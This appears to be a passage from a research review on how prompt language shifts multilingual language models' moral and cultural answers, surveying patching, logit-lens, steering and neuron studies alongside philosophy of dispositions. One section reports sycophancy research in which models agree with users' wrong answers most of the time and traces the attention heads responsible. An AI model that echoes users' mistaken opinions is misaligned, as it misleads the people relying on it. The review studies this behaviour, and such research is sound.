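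Missing answers cause a related problem, because a comparison between two languages can then cover different questions in each. When asked to answer as a human, GPT-3.5 gave a usable reply to every question in Hindi but to only 38 percent of those in Russian. GPT-4 gave usable replies to 92 percent in Japanese and 36 percent in Persian. Missing answers mainly affected the older OpenAI models. Qwen always gave a usable reply, and DeepSeek and Gemini nearly always did.

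Even official survey translations are not always equivalent. The English version of the World Values Survey asks whether "having casual sex" is justifiable. The German version asks about frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, and the Arabic version asks about sex outside a formal marriage. A model with one consistent view of sexual morality could reasonably give three different answers. The human data have the same flaw, because people in each country answered their own version. If a model matches those people more closely when prompted in their language, the match may therefore come partly from the wording of the question rather than from shared values.

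Despite these problems, both studies found that naming a culture in an English prompt brings the answers closer to those of people from that culture than prompting in its language does. If an English prompt can move the answers towards those of Chinese respondents, the model can use information about Chinese values without any Chinese text in the prompt. So a difference between its English and Chinese answers need not mean that it has a separate set of values for each language. The prompt language may work partly as a hint about who is asking and where they live, though a weaker one than naming the culture.

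## What it would mean for a value difference to arise late

The evidence for shared concepts makes it tempting to conclude that a model's values are shared too, and that differences between its answers must come from the last steps of processing. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. The model turns a dilemma into the same concepts in every language.
2. It weighs these concepts in the same way in every language.
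3. It therefore forms the same judgment in every language.
4. So if the answers differ, the difference arises afterwards, when the model puts the judgment into words.

The patching experiments support the claim about concepts, at least for simple nouns and some grammar. They don't test the claim about weighing, which the conclusion also depends on.

### From shared concepts to shared values

Suppose a model has to choose between two verdicts on the paternity-test story: A, which condemns the parents, and B, which supports them. A positive score favours A. Unfairness to the girlfriend raises the score, and loyalty to the family lowers it. In both languages, the model represents fairness with a strength of 1.0 and loyalty with a strength of 0.8, so the score is

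$$s = w_{\text{fair}} \times 1.0 - w_{\text{loyal}} \times 0.8$$

Even if the two concepts are represented identically in both languages, different weights can produce opposite verdicts. If the weights are 1.5 and 0.75 in English, the score is 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.9, and the model's answer condemns the parents. If they are 0.6 and 1.5 in Chinese, the score is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, and the answer supports them.

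A transformer could easily work like this. A neuron in the middle layers takes in the whole residual stream, which contains information about the language from the first layers on. The neuron could be active only when the text is about family loyalty and in Chinese, and then push towards B. It would be language-specific but have no role in choosing Chinese words.

Some evidence suggests that training in one language changes how a model behaves in others. Dumas and colleagues cite findings that safety training in English alone, including training against toxic text, carries over to other languages. But a model's aversion to insults could carry over completely while its judgments in close calls between fairness and loyalty still differed between languages.

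The models' answers give mixed evidence about the weights. In Li and colleagues' regressions, the order of the moral concerns was similar in English and Chinese. *One Model, Many Morals* found larger differences for some other languages. Wording about fairness made the models more likely to permit an action in English, Chinese and Russian but less likely in Spanish. Wording about loyalty made them less likely to permit an action in English and Chinese but much more likely in Hindi. However, the researchers measured this wording with translations of an English dictionary of moral terms, which may not pick out the same ideas in every language. Regressions on answers also can't show at which layer a model applies its weights.

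The argument works better for facts. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) also found that models retrieve facts before translating them. If the middle layers contain the right answer and the model then gives a wrong one, it makes sense to call this a conversion error. A moral dilemma has no agreed answer to look for. If a model leaned towards condemning the parents at layer 18 and supported them at layer 30, it might have reached a judgment and lost it on the way to the output, or it might still have been weighing the considerations at layer 18.

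### Three senses of "late"

A value difference can arise late in the layers, late in the written answer or late in training, and these are easy to confuse. Li and colleagues write that, in their results, the instability arises mainly when the model generates the output rather than when it reads the story, and they suggest that evidence about the last layers may help explain why. But the output in their experiment includes a passage of reasoning, and the model uses all its layers to generate each token.

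It is hard to tell where a difference begins, even within one pass through the layers. Research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion, is a useful comparison because it also studies answers that change with something in the prompt that shouldn't affect them. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave seven models multiple-choice questions with a wrong opinion added, such as "I believe the right answer is B". On average, the models agreed with the user 63.7 percent of the time. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the logit lens showed no strong preference in the first ten layers, and the user's answer became dominant around layer 19. The difference between the lens's predictions with and without the opinion peaked around layer 23. The paper interprets this as a late shift in preference followed by a deeper change in the representation.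 But both measurements rely on the logit lens, so the cause may lie earlier.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, used activation patching to look for the cause. At one layer at a time, they copied the last token's state from a run without the opinion into a run with it. If $\Delta$ is the score of the model's original answer minus the score of the answer it switched to, the share of the change that the copy undoes at layer $l$ is

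$$R(l) = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}(l) - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}$$

A value of 0 means the copy had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the original preference. The control repeated this with prompts that contained no opinion but had the letters of two options swapped, so that the correct answer had a different letter.

In the control, $R$ stayed near 0 through layer 16 and jumped at layer 17, where the logit lens also began to show an answer. When the prompt included the opinion, $R$ began to rise around layer 12, so the opinion had reached the last token several layers before it was visible in the predicted words. Disabling a few of the early attention heads that carried the opinion removed most of the sycophancy in Llama and barely affected accuracy on questions without an opinion. In the Mistral and Gemma models tested, the signal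 was spread over more heads.

The prompt language could act the same way. The logit lens might first show different verdicts in English and Chinese at layer 28, even though the cause of the difference entered at layer 12. The comparison is limited because an opinion, unlike a language, points to a particular answer. Chen and colleagues found that a different set of heads changed the response when the user only asked "Are you sure?" without naming an answer.

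A difference can also build up over the course of the written answer, since each word feeds into the next. If $r$ is the text of the reasoning, the probability that the model supports the parents when it reasons in language $\ell$ is

$$P(\text{support} \mid \ell) = \sum_r P(r \mid \ell)\, P(\text{support} \mid r, \ell)$$

Suppose that the last layers slightly favour different opening words, so that the reasoning begins with the parents' fears in 40 percent of English runs and 60 percent of Chinese ones. Otherwise it begins with the girlfriend's situation. Suppose also that, whichever the language, the model supports the parents 80 percent of the time after the first opening and 30 percent after the second. It then supports them in

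$$0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.3 = 50\%$$

of English runs and

$$0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 60\%$$

of Chinese ones. The verdicts differ by ten points although the model draws the same conclusions from the same reasoning in both languages. Real reasoning contains many such choices, and their effects can add up or cancel out. So the measured effect of reasoning language on verdicts is compatible with both the late-output and the core-difference account.

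It would help to measure the model's preference before it starts to write, as *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) does for sycophancy. At the first output token, the paper compares the scores of the unbiased and sycophantic answers at every layer, with and without written reasoning. Researchers could do the same with a dilemma in English and Chinese. If the preferences already differed at that point, the written reasoning could not be the cause of the difference.

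"Late in training" usually means during the assistant training that follows pretraining. A difference that arises then can come from any layer that the developers don't freeze. von Rad and colleagues give an example from factual recall. When asked a question in Spanish, their original model retrieved "London" but failed to produce "Londres". After training for consistency across languages, the Spanish form began to rise in the early layers and overtook the English one in later layers. Conversely, a model could learn during pretraining to prefer certain Chinese words and apply that preference only in its last layers.

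*One Model, Many Morals* tried to trace more than 26,000 moral answers to training text. The training stage that the matching texts came from varied with the language of the answer. But only about 3 percent of the wording overlapped, so the matches are weak evidence about where the answers came from.

### A toy example and what the two accounts predict

The late-output and core-difference accounts can produce exactly the same answers. To see this, suppose the preference for A over B is the sum of a core score, which the middle layers compute, and an offset that the last layers add for each language:

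$$P(\text{A}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{core} + \text{offset})}}$$

The three models in the table give the same answers. The last column shows the result of copying the English core into the Chinese run while leaving the Chinese offset in place.

| Model | English core and offset | Chinese core and offset | A in English | A in Chinese | A in Chinese with the English core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
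| Late-output | 0.4, +0.5 | 0.4, −1.0 | 71% | 35% | 35% |
| Core-difference | 0.9, 0 | −0.6, 0 | 71% | 35% | 71% |
| Mixed | 0.7, +0.2 | −0.1, −0.5 | 71% | 35% | 55% |

Asking these models about the dilemma repeatedly would not distinguish them, because their totals are always 0.9 in English and −0.6 in Chinese. Copying the English core into the Chinese run does distinguish them. In the late-output model the two cores are equal, so the copy changes nothing. In the core-difference model it reproduces the English answer. In the mixed model it raises the total from −0.6 to 0.2, which undoes 0.8/1.5, or about 53 percent, of the difference by the measure Chen and colleagues used.

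In a real model, nobody knows in advance which layer contains the finished core, so experimenters need to repeat the copy throughout the network. In the earlier example, fairness and loyalty had the same strengths in both languages, so copying them before the model had weighed them would leave the Chinese answer at 35 percent. This would look like support for the late-output account, although the difference arose in the middle layers. A copy that has no effect at one layer shows at most that the difference arises, or reaches the copied position, after that layer. The late-output account predicts that the English preference will return only when experimenters copy from the last layers, while the core-difference account predicts that it will return from the middle layers on.

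Real patching results are also harder to interpret because a copied state contains more than the judgment. In the translation experiments by Dumas and colleagues, a copied state could change the output language as well as the concept. If the same happened with a moral dilemma, the copied English state would include the English offset. The late-output model's total would then be 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, and it would choose A 71 percent of the time, as the core-difference account also predicts.

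Experimenters could reduce this problem by asking for an answer in English in both prompts and varying only the language of the story, though the copied state would still contain a marker of the story's language. They could also copy states from unrelated English dilemmas to measure the effect of the language change alone. Or they could copy only the direction that represents the verdict, if they can find one that doesn't also encode the language.

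If the difference arises in the last layers, disabling the components there that respond to language should bring the verdicts closer. If the offset belongs to particular Chinese words, asking for a letter instead of a word should shrink the gap. Such an offset should also leave other uses of the judgment mostly unchanged, so the model might give the parents similar advice in both languages even though its one-word verdicts differ. If the core differs, the advice should usually shift with the verdict.

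The change in baseline severity that Li and colleagues found looks like the offset in the toy example, but it isn't evidence for the late-output account, because middle layers can also add a constant. We can test for a constant offset by looking at which verdicts change. With offsets of +0.5 and −1.0, the more likely verdict differs between the languages only when the core is between −0.5 and 1.0, and it is then always A in English and B in Chinese. Many of the Reddit verdicts that flipped may have been close calls of this kind, but they flipped in both directions. If that happens within a single model, a constant offset can't fully explain the flips.

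### What counts as the model's disposition

Even if the late-output account were right, it would still be unclear whether the model has one underlying disposition that its Chinese answers misrepresent, or a disposition to answer differently in Chinese, because that depends on what a disposition is.

On the simplest philosophical analysis of dispositions, something is disposed to do M in circumstances C if it would do M in those circumstances. A glass is fragile, for example, if it would break when struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) sets out this analysis and its problems. On this analysis, a model that would support the parents when asked in Chinese is disposed to do so, whichever layer is responsible. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses a similar view from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, on which to desire something is to be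 disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The paper points out that such accounts require no particular internal structure.

On the tendency reading, the model need not have two separate sets of values. Many philosophers accept that a single disposition can produce different effects in different circumstances. An electron's charge, for example, disposes it to experience different forces at different distances from another charge. Similarly, a model that takes the prompt language as a clue to where a family lives could have one disposition that leads to different verdicts in different languages.

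We could also say that the model has a value only to some degree. Schwitzgebel (2022), in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, compares belief to a personality trait, which a person can have more or less fully. He would say that someone who acts like a theist on Sundays and an atheist on weekdays is in between the two beliefs. A model that defends the girlfriend in English and the parents in Chinese might be in between two values in the same way.

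Schwitzgebel contrasts his view with representationalism, which he thinks is probably the dominant view among philosophers. On that view, a belief is a stored representation available for use in reasoning. Someone who has the representation but fails to retrieve it when it is relevant still has the belief, and only their performance has failed. Applied to values, this supports the inner-evaluation reading, on which the late-output model's real preference is the core score of 0.4 and the offsets distort how it is expressed. But with a core score of 0.4 and no offset, the model would choose A 60 percent of the time, which it doesn't do in either language.

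An inner state also has to influence behaviour in the right way to count as a belief or value. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) asks whether internal representations can be beliefs if they don't stably guide behaviour across different prompts. The core in the toy example arguably passes this test. Increasing it from 0.4 to 1.4 would raise the probability of A in Chinese from 35 to 60 percent, so it still influences the Chinese answer even though the offset usually outweighs it. If changing the core made no difference in Chinese, there would be little reason to call it the model's value in that language.

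One could also combine the two readings and say that the model has a shared disposition which the last layers mask. Philosophers illustrate masking with a fragile glass wrapped in packing material, which wouldn't break if struck but is still fragile. But the packing is separate from the glass, whereas the last layers are part of the model and stay the same across conversations. Handfield and Bird (2007), in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, discuss a similar case, in which people supposedly have a disposition to follow a rule but other states of theirs interfere with it. They argue that we can't credit people with this masked disposition, because some of the interfering states are relatively permanent and internal to the person. By that argument, a stable late difference is part of what the model is disposed to do.

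Ashwell (2010), in *Superficial Dispositionalism*, argues that if masks exist at all, they can be internal. Her example is a poisonous berry with an indigestible skin. Anyone can swallow it whole without harm, but it still seems right to call it poisonous, since removing the skin would only expose poison that was already there. If disabling a few late components made a model's verdicts agree across languages and left its other abilities intact, it would be natural to think of those components as masks too. In the toy example, however, the English answer would also be masked, because the English offset is +0.5, so there would be no reason to treat the English answer as the one that reflects the model's real values.

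The tendency reading is the one that matters to someone who asks for advice in Chinese, because they get the same answer wherever the difference arises. A developer who wants to change the model, or predict what it will do in an untested language, cares whether a shared evaluation underlies the answers.

Researchers may be able to test for such an evaluation without locating it in the layers. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) examines whether a single latent belief state can predict a model's different outputs, and leaves open whether a belief requires a particular kind of internal state. To apply the same idea to values, researchers could estimate a score for each dilemma from a model's English answers, then check whether that score, after one fixed correction for language, also predicts the model's Chinese verdicts and advice. If it did, it would make sense to speak of a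 shared evaluation, but the case for one would be much weaker if the correction had to change from one dilemma to the next.

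## Where the culture associated with the prompt language enters the computation

In the dilemma about the shower, the Chinese answer brought in Chinese family culture, although nothing in the story placed the family in China. Researchers have looked for the layers where an assumption like this takes effect, but almost always with questions about facts and customs, such as common names, snacks, school terms or gods. These questions have a typical answer for each country, which makes the effect easy to measure. They don't test values, though, because associating Japan with green pumpkins, for example, doesn't require a moral judgment.

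### A language is a weaker cue than a country

The pumpkin example comes from Veselovsky and colleagues. When asked in English what colour a pumpkin is, Japanese people often say green, because most pumpkins in Japan are green, but they say orange when the question is about America. GPT-4o, by contrast, answered "orange" when asked in Japanese, and "green" only when the question mentioned Japan. The model could give the Japanese answer, but prompting it in Japanese was not enough to elicit it.

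To measure this, the researchers gave seven models questions with two options, one American and one from a country where people speak Turkish, Russian, French or Bengali. A question might ask which of two names is more common "here". They compared an English question that began with a sentence such as "I live in Turkey" with a Turkish version that named no country:

$$\text{gap} = P(\text{local answer} \mid \text{English, country stated}) - P(\text{local answer} \mid \text{translated, no country})$$

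The gap was usually above 10 points and reached 68 for a small Aya model in Bengali. Larger models had smaller gaps, with 35 points in Gemma-2-9B and 22 in the 27-billion-parameter version. Adding one word before the translated question, such as the name of a local dish, currency or city, closed much of the gap, so the models can pick up a culture from small hints.

Some of the gap has other causes. GPT-4o declined to answer 64 percent of the questions about cities when they named no country, which is reasonable if "here" could be anywhere. The models also did better on American answers when the prompt said "I live in the United States" than when it was simply in English, so they don't treat every English speaker as an American.

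### Copying a choice without its label

Veselovsky and colleagues then used activation patching to find where Gemma-2-9B turns these cues into a local answer. They copied the model's state at the last token of a source prompt into its run on a target prompt, one layer at a time. For example, the source prompt was in Russian and labelled its options A and B, and the target prompt asked the same question in English and labelled them 1 and 2. Without patching, the model chose the American name in English.

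The different labels distinguish three outcomes. If the model answers "1", the copy had no effect. If it answers "2", the copied state has changed the choice, but the model still takes the label from the English prompt. If it answers "B", the copied state already contains the finished answer to the Russian prompt.

Copies from early layers had no effect. With copies from layer 23, the model became much more likely to give the local answer under the English prompt's own label. At layer 30 this likelihood dropped, and the model gave the source prompt's letter instead. Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers, so these layers are at relative depths of 0.55 and 0.71.

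In a second version, both prompts were in the same language and only the source prompt stated a country. The local answer rose and fell at the same two layers, but the effect was stronger. Veselovsky and colleagues suggest that language and stated country act through the same mechanism. That is plausible, but the matching layers are weak evidence for it, because they may be the layers where any multiple-choice answer can be copied. Qian and Scherrer found that answers to ordinary reading-comprehension questions begin to transfer at relative depths of 0.44 to 0.59 in three other models. Running the same patching on questions unrelated to culture would show whether layers 23 to 30 are specific to cultural questions.

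The drop at layer 30 is more informative about the two accounts. By then the copied state contains the letter of the source prompt's answer, so the prompt language has already affected the choice with twelve layers left. For these questions at least, the difference arises before the last few layers.

It is less clear how much earlier the culture enters the computation. As Qian and Scherrer point out, patching the last token shows where information becomes available at that position, but the model may have computed it elsewhere. The state at layer 23 could contain the choice of "Sergey", or only the information that the user is probably Russian, which later layers use to make the choice. It could also contain just "the second option", if the options come in the same order in both prompts. In that case, the model would have made the cultural choice before layer 23.

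*YaPO* (2026) ran a similar search, comparing prompts with and without a stated country, and selected layer 15 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 28 of Gemma-2-9B. These layers are in the same part of the network, at relative depths of 0.58 and 0.67.

### Steering towards a country

Veselovsky and colleagues also steered the model with vectors built from prompts with and without a stated country. Local answers became more common when the steering was applied between about layers 19 and 28 (relative depths of 0.45 to 0.67). The table shows how often Gemma-2-9B gave the local answer. One vector came from English prompts on all the topics, and the other came only from translated questions about names.

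| Questions | No country stated | With the English vector | With the names vector | Country stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 60.7% | 72.1% | 74.8% | 90.9% |
| Cities | 42.6% | 68.5% | 66.7% | 100% |
| An existing test of cultural knowledge | 75.2% | 78.4% | 76.9% | 86.0% |
| Questions written by OpenAI's o1-preview | 55.7% | 62.4% | 63.5% | 78.6% |

The vector from questions about names also worked for questions about cities, so it must represent more than Turkish or Russian names. It seems to represent something more general, such as where the user lives. Vectors from English prompts also worked when the question was in another language, which suggests this representation is shared between languages.

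If a Turkish prompt activates the shared representation of "the user lives in Turkey" more strongly than an English prompt does, that representation could itself produce a core difference between the answers.

The researchers also averaged the vectors for all countries except one and applied the result to the country they had left out. For Russia, this raised the share of local answers from 55.1 to 69.1 percent, while a vector made from translated prompts that included Russia raised it to 74.4 percent. Gemma may therefore have a general direction for answering in line with the local culture, whichever culture that is. But one option was always American, so the vector might only have steered Gemma away from the American answer. The improvement was similar when every option came from a different culture, but Veselovsky and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

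Steering with language vectors had a weaker effect than steering with country vectors. The language vectors were made by subtracting the states for English questions from those for their translations, and the country vectors by subtracting the states for prompts that don't name a country from those for prompts that do. Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7*, steered models with language vectors taken from parallel sentences and tested them on cultural questions. The gains were modest and depended heavily on the layer, and performance got worse for some combinations of language and region. So the direction that marks a text as written in Turkish is probably different from the one that makes an answer reflect Turkish culture, although the first may help activate the second.

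### When the language competes with a stated identity

Adapting to the prompt language is often reasonable when the model knows nothing else about the user, but it is harder to defend when the user has said where they are from. Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen studied the second case in *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*. In their opening example, a British user who asks about literature gets Shakespeare when the question is in English but Cervantes when it is in Spanish.

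They took everyday questions, such as what the most popular sport is, removed any mention of a country and translated them into eight languages. Each answer option was typical of a particular country. The models answered 391 such items in every language, with or without an instruction such as "You are a person from Mexico". To measure agreement between languages, the researchers used a version of Fleiss's kappa,

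$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is how often two languages give the same answer and $P_e$ is how often they would do so by chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Invalid answers count as disagreements. The persona figures below are averages over eight nationalities:

| Model | Agreement, no persona | Agreement, with persona | Answers that match the persona's country |
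|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.309 | 0.324 | 42.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.409 | 0.424 | 49.9% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.581 | 0.618 | 58.4% |

Stating a nationality barely made the answers more consistent. If a model chose each of four options equally often, $P_e$ would be 0.25, and Llama's score of 0.424 would mean that its answers in two languages matched about 57 percent of the time.

Some of the disagreement has causes other than culture. Agreement was lower among the languages with less training text, where a model is more likely to misread a question, and about 7 percent of the checked samples had small translation problems. The questions are also about customs, so a model that names the wrong popular sport for a Mexican user has failed to follow an instruction without expressing a value.

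To find where the local answers come from, Resck and colleagues applied the logit lens at each layer, noted the option letter with the highest score and identified the country that option was typical of. In Llama-3.1-8B, answers typical of the country they had paired with the prompt language, such as Mexican answers to Spanish questions, became much more common around layers 22 to 25, a relative depth of 0.69 to 0.78.

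To check whether the surge arose only because the model increasingly favoured a country like the United States in every language, the researchers fitted a line to each country's share of the answers across the layers. For every country except Algeria, the line rose most steeply when the question was in that country's language. In the other two models, that language produced one of the two steepest rises for six of the eight countries.

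The lens could have missed an earlier cause, though, because it detects a choice only once the model has connected it to a letter. In Gemma-2-9B, patching changed the choice from layer 23 but did not carry over the letter until layer 30. A lens that detects letters would show little between those layers. If Llama works similarly, it could have selected the Mexican option well before layer 22.

Agreement between languages also rose sharply between about layers 22 and 25. If these layers were adding cultural differences to an answer that all languages shared, agreement should have fallen. The rise suggests that the lens can't decode most answers, cultural or not, until about this depth.

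The surge also can't come from the choice of words in the output language, because the option letters were the same in all eight languages. The prompt template for this analysis contains no persona, so the results show how the model fills in a country when the user hasn't given one, but they don't show where the language overrides a stated identity. Resck and colleagues call for activation patching to find the cause.

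Training each model to prefer the answer it had given in the largest number of languages made its answers more consistent, raising agreement by 0.07 to 0.10. In Llama, this also lowered the share of answers that matched a stated persona from 49.9 to 43.1 percent. The study did not establish whether the training changed the underlying representations or only the behaviour built on them.

### Different paths for different languages

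Cho, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Language over Content*, compared whole paths through a model instead of single layers. They used transcoders to trace how Gemma-2-2B completes sentences such as "The most famous football player in the UK is". Each path is an attribution graph, whose connections have weights for how strongly one feature influences another. If $w_e$ and $w'_e$ are the weights of connection $e$ in two graphs, their overlap is

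$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\sum_e \min(w_e, w'_e)}{\sum_e \max(w_e, w'_e)}$$

The questions were about seven countries, and the researchers translated each question into the languages of all seven. When only the country changed, the overlap varied widely, from 0.15 to 0.56 for questions in American English. When only the language changed, from English to Spanish or Chinese, the overlap was 0.02 or 0.03. Between American and British English, which the study treats as two languages, it was at least 0.89. Cho and colleagues conclude that the language of a question affects the path far more than the country does, and that models store cultural knowledge mainly in language-dependent paths.

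The first conclusion follows from the numbers, but the second is doubtful. The measure covers the whole path, including the features that recognise word pieces and those that produce the next word. These would differ between English and Chinese even if everything in between were shared. The measure is also stricter than counting shared features, because a connection counts as shared only if both features it links are shared. If two languages shared a random half of their features, only about a quarter of the possible connections would count as shared.

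The Korean results suggest that the measure picks up something other than culture. The paths for questions about South Korea overlapped by about 0.3 with those for questions about Spain and Mexico. The paths for questions about North Korea overlapped by 0.35 to 0.38 with those for the United States, the United Kingdom and China. No overlap between the two groups was above 0.10. No cultural difference would divide the countries this way, so the wording of the sentences may be responsible. Cho and colleagues say the reason is unclear.

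They did not change any of the paths to see how the answers would be affected. The steering experiments did intervene, on a larger model of the same family, and a country vector derived from English prompts also worked in other languages. So the knowledge is not confined to separate paths for each language, even if the paths as a whole look different.

### When the wrong culture appears first

Most of this evidence suggests that the culture associated with the prompt language enters in the middle layers, but in at least one case the later layers seem to change an answer's content. Zhong and colleagues asked Llama-2 in Japanese for the month in which the Japanese school year begins. The answer is April, which in Japanese is literally "month four". At the intermediate layers, the logit lens gave nine, for September, when American schools typically start. Four appeared only in the later layers.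 The bilingual LLM-jp didn't show this change from nine to four, and in Swallow, which had extra training on Japanese, nine appeared just once, at layer 36 of 40.

Zhong and colleagues take this to mean that the culture of the latent language biases the intermediate layers, and that the later layers then adjust the answer to the target language. If so, the last layers do more than translate. But the question was in Japanese and also named Japan, so either could have caused the correction. The lens may also have shown nine only because "start of the school year" is strongly and directly associated with September, while the state already contained the information about Japan that later layers would use. The researchers describe their set of such questions as small and show only this one in detail.

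The example is still a reason not to treat the middle layers as holding a model's real opinion. The answer read from those layers, that Japanese schools start in September, was wrong, and nobody would say that Llama-2 "really" believed it.

In *CulTrace*, Yu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found a similar order with a different method. They trained a second language model, separately for each layer, to answer questions about the internal states of Llama-3.1-8B. As Llama processed a question about snacks in South Korean shopping malls, they asked this decoder what the assistant was thinking about. At layer 8, the decoder described a snack and its cultural significance. It described the snack as Japanese at layers 10 to 14 and as Korean from layer 18. At layer 22, it identified the snack as hotteok, a filled pancake, which was the answer Llama then gave.

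The topic typically came first, then the culture and then the answer. On average, the right culture first appeared at layer 12.8 for questions about China, 13.2 for the United States and 21.9 for Algeria. Before that, the decoder often gave a wider region, such as North Africa, or a default culture, which was Japan in Llama and the United States in a small Gemma model.

The decoder is itself a language model, so it may fill in details that aren't in the state. If a state contained only "a snack, somewhere in East Asia", the decoder might well output "Japan". Yu and colleagues found that the decoder's explanations matched the model's later reasoning better when the decoder was given the right states than when it was given states from science questions or random noise. This shows the decoder uses the states, but it doesn't rule out such guesses.

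All the questions were in English and named the culture or something specific to it. The results therefore show how long a model takes to identify a culture specified in the question. When the culture is suggested only by the prompt language, the model may take longer to identify it, or may identify it differently.

### Neurons for a culture

Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, tried to separate culture from language at the level of neurons. They used the entropy method of Tang and colleagues to find neurons that are active mainly on Wikipedia text in one language. They then applied the same method to collections of text about six cultures and excluded neurons already classed as specific to the matching language. On average, 56.7 percent of the culture neurons remained, which they call "pure" culture neurons.

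Most of these neurons were in the upper layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, switching off all of a culture's neurons made the model worse at predicting text from that culture. Switching off only the pure ones caused about 76 percent of that damage. Predictions of text from other cultures hardly changed, and switching off random neurons made almost no difference.

The word "pure" is too strong. Both lists contain only the 1 percent of neurons with the lowest entropy, so a neuron that narrowly misses the language list can still count as purely cultural. The two kinds of text also differ in more than culture. The collections include slang, irony, dialogue, poetry and survey statements, while Wikipedia is written in one fairly uniform style. Much of the material for each culture also seems to be in that culture's language, such as the German item "Familie ist wichtig in meinem Leben" ("Family is important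 in my life"). A neuron that responds to informal German would therefore be counted as a neuron for German culture. The evidence would be more convincing if the same neurons also responded to English texts about Germany.

Unlike most work on the subject, this study includes values, since its collections draw on the World Values Survey and on sets of moral norms. But it mixes these with proverbs, dialects and general knowledge, and measures only how well the model predicts the text. A neuron that helps predict the sentence about family might contribute to a judgment about family loyalty, or it might only help with the wording.

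### Gods that models recognise but don't name

Knowledge of a culture can also be present in a model without reaching the answer. Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026), in *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, tested this with mythology in 18 open models. They chose 27 roles, such as the sun god, and listed who fills each role in ten traditions. A simple classifier then tried to identify the tradition from the model's internal states as it read a figure's name and role. The models also had to pick the right figure from ten options and to produce the name without any options:

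| Task | Average over 18 models |
|---|---|
| Classifier identifies the tradition from internal states | 79% |
| Model picks the right name from ten | 67% |
| Model produces the right name itself | 26% |

Chelombitko and colleagues conclude that the models represent the cultural distinction but lose it when producing output. They also copied states from one tradition's prompt into another's at different depths in each model. The copying most often made the model prefer the first tradition's name at a relative depth between 0.75 and 1.00, with a median of 0.89 across models. The right names appeared in the logit lens readings only in the last 12 percent of the layers.

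However, the classifier had an easier task than the model. It received states from prompts that already contained the name, so it only had to place a figure like Perun in the right tradition, while the model had to recall Perun from a description. People also recognise many names they can't recall, and we wouldn't say they had retrieved those names and then lost them before speaking. A classifier given only the spelling of the names reached 60 percent, so much of the 79 percent may not require any knowledge of mythology.

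The patching results peak late largely because of the method. A state from the last layers contains the next word almost in its final form, so copying it will change the preferred name wherever in the network the model chose that name. The Gemma-2-9B experiment avoided this problem by giving the options different labels in the two prompts. In the mythology study, the depth at which copying starts to have an effect is more informative than the peak. Copying had no effect in roughly the first third of the network, and its effect grew through the middle. The researchers patched only every fourth layer, for a handful of roles and pairs of traditions, so these depths are approximate.

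The study also varied the language of the question. Models correctly named Greek figures 24 percentage points more often in English than in modern Greek, but they did 7 points better on Chinese figures in Chinese than in English. A model's success on a given figure correlated more strongly between five wordings in one language (0.57 on average) than between languages (0.29). Counting an answer as correct if the model got it right in either language raised the share of correct answers by about a third.

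The prompt language affects which facts a model can recall. Chelombitko and colleagues locate this effect in the output stage, but the behaviour would look the same if the language affected recall in the middle layers. The result suggests that a model's answers about values may also differ between languages for reasons unrelated to norms. A model may recall an obligation to one's parents when prompted in Chinese but not in English, even if it would give the obligation the same weight in both.

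### Whether "late" is the right word

Converted to relative depth, the results cover most of the network:

| What the experiment detected | Model | Layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right culture first appears in decoded descriptions (averages per culture) | Llama-3.1-8B | 12 to 22 of 32 | 0.38–0.68 |
| A steering vector for a country works well | Gemma-2-9B | 19 to 28 of 42 | 0.45–0.67 |
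| A copied state changes the choice but not the label | Gemma-2-9B | 23 to 30 of 42 | 0.55–0.71 |
| Local answers surge in the logit lens | Llama-3.1-8B | 22 to 25 of 32 | 0.69–0.78 |
| A copied state changes the preferred name most often | 18 models | varies | 0.75–1.00 |

The layer where culture appears depends on the method used to detect it. Tests for a finished letter or name detect it in the last third of the network, while tests for the culture itself, or for a choice that has no label yet, detect it in the middle. "Late" is therefore a fair description only of when a cultural answer becomes readable as a word or a letter. In the experiments best suited to detecting when the culture begins to affect the answer, the effect is present by the middle layers.

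Some components that matter lie even earlier. Floro and Benedetto (2026), in *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, asked models to make a decision instead of recalling a fact. In one question, a festival needs a speaker on feng shui and has two equally experienced candidates, one Chinese and one white American. The model can choose either person or answer that both are equally suitable. The researchers measured how strongly it leaned towards treating them equally:

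$$S = \ln \frac{P(\text{either})}{P(\text{first person}) + P(\text{second person})}$$

They compared pairs of prompts that differed in whether one candidate belonged to the culture in question. $S$ was lower when one did, so the models leaned further towards choosing a person. In each of the four model families tested, they found two or three attention heads that contributed to this difference. When they stopped these heads from connecting the relevant person to the cultural item, the difference shrank by 9 to 23 percent. Doing the same to random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. The contributing heads are in layers 7 to 16 of models with 32 to 42 layers, at relative depths of about 0.2 to 0.4.

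The same heads mattered in versions of the models without assistant training, so the mechanism probably forms in pretraining. When the models were asked directly which person the item was associated with, their answers depended on the association three to six times as strongly as their decisions did, so a lack of knowledge does not explain the weaker effect on decisions.

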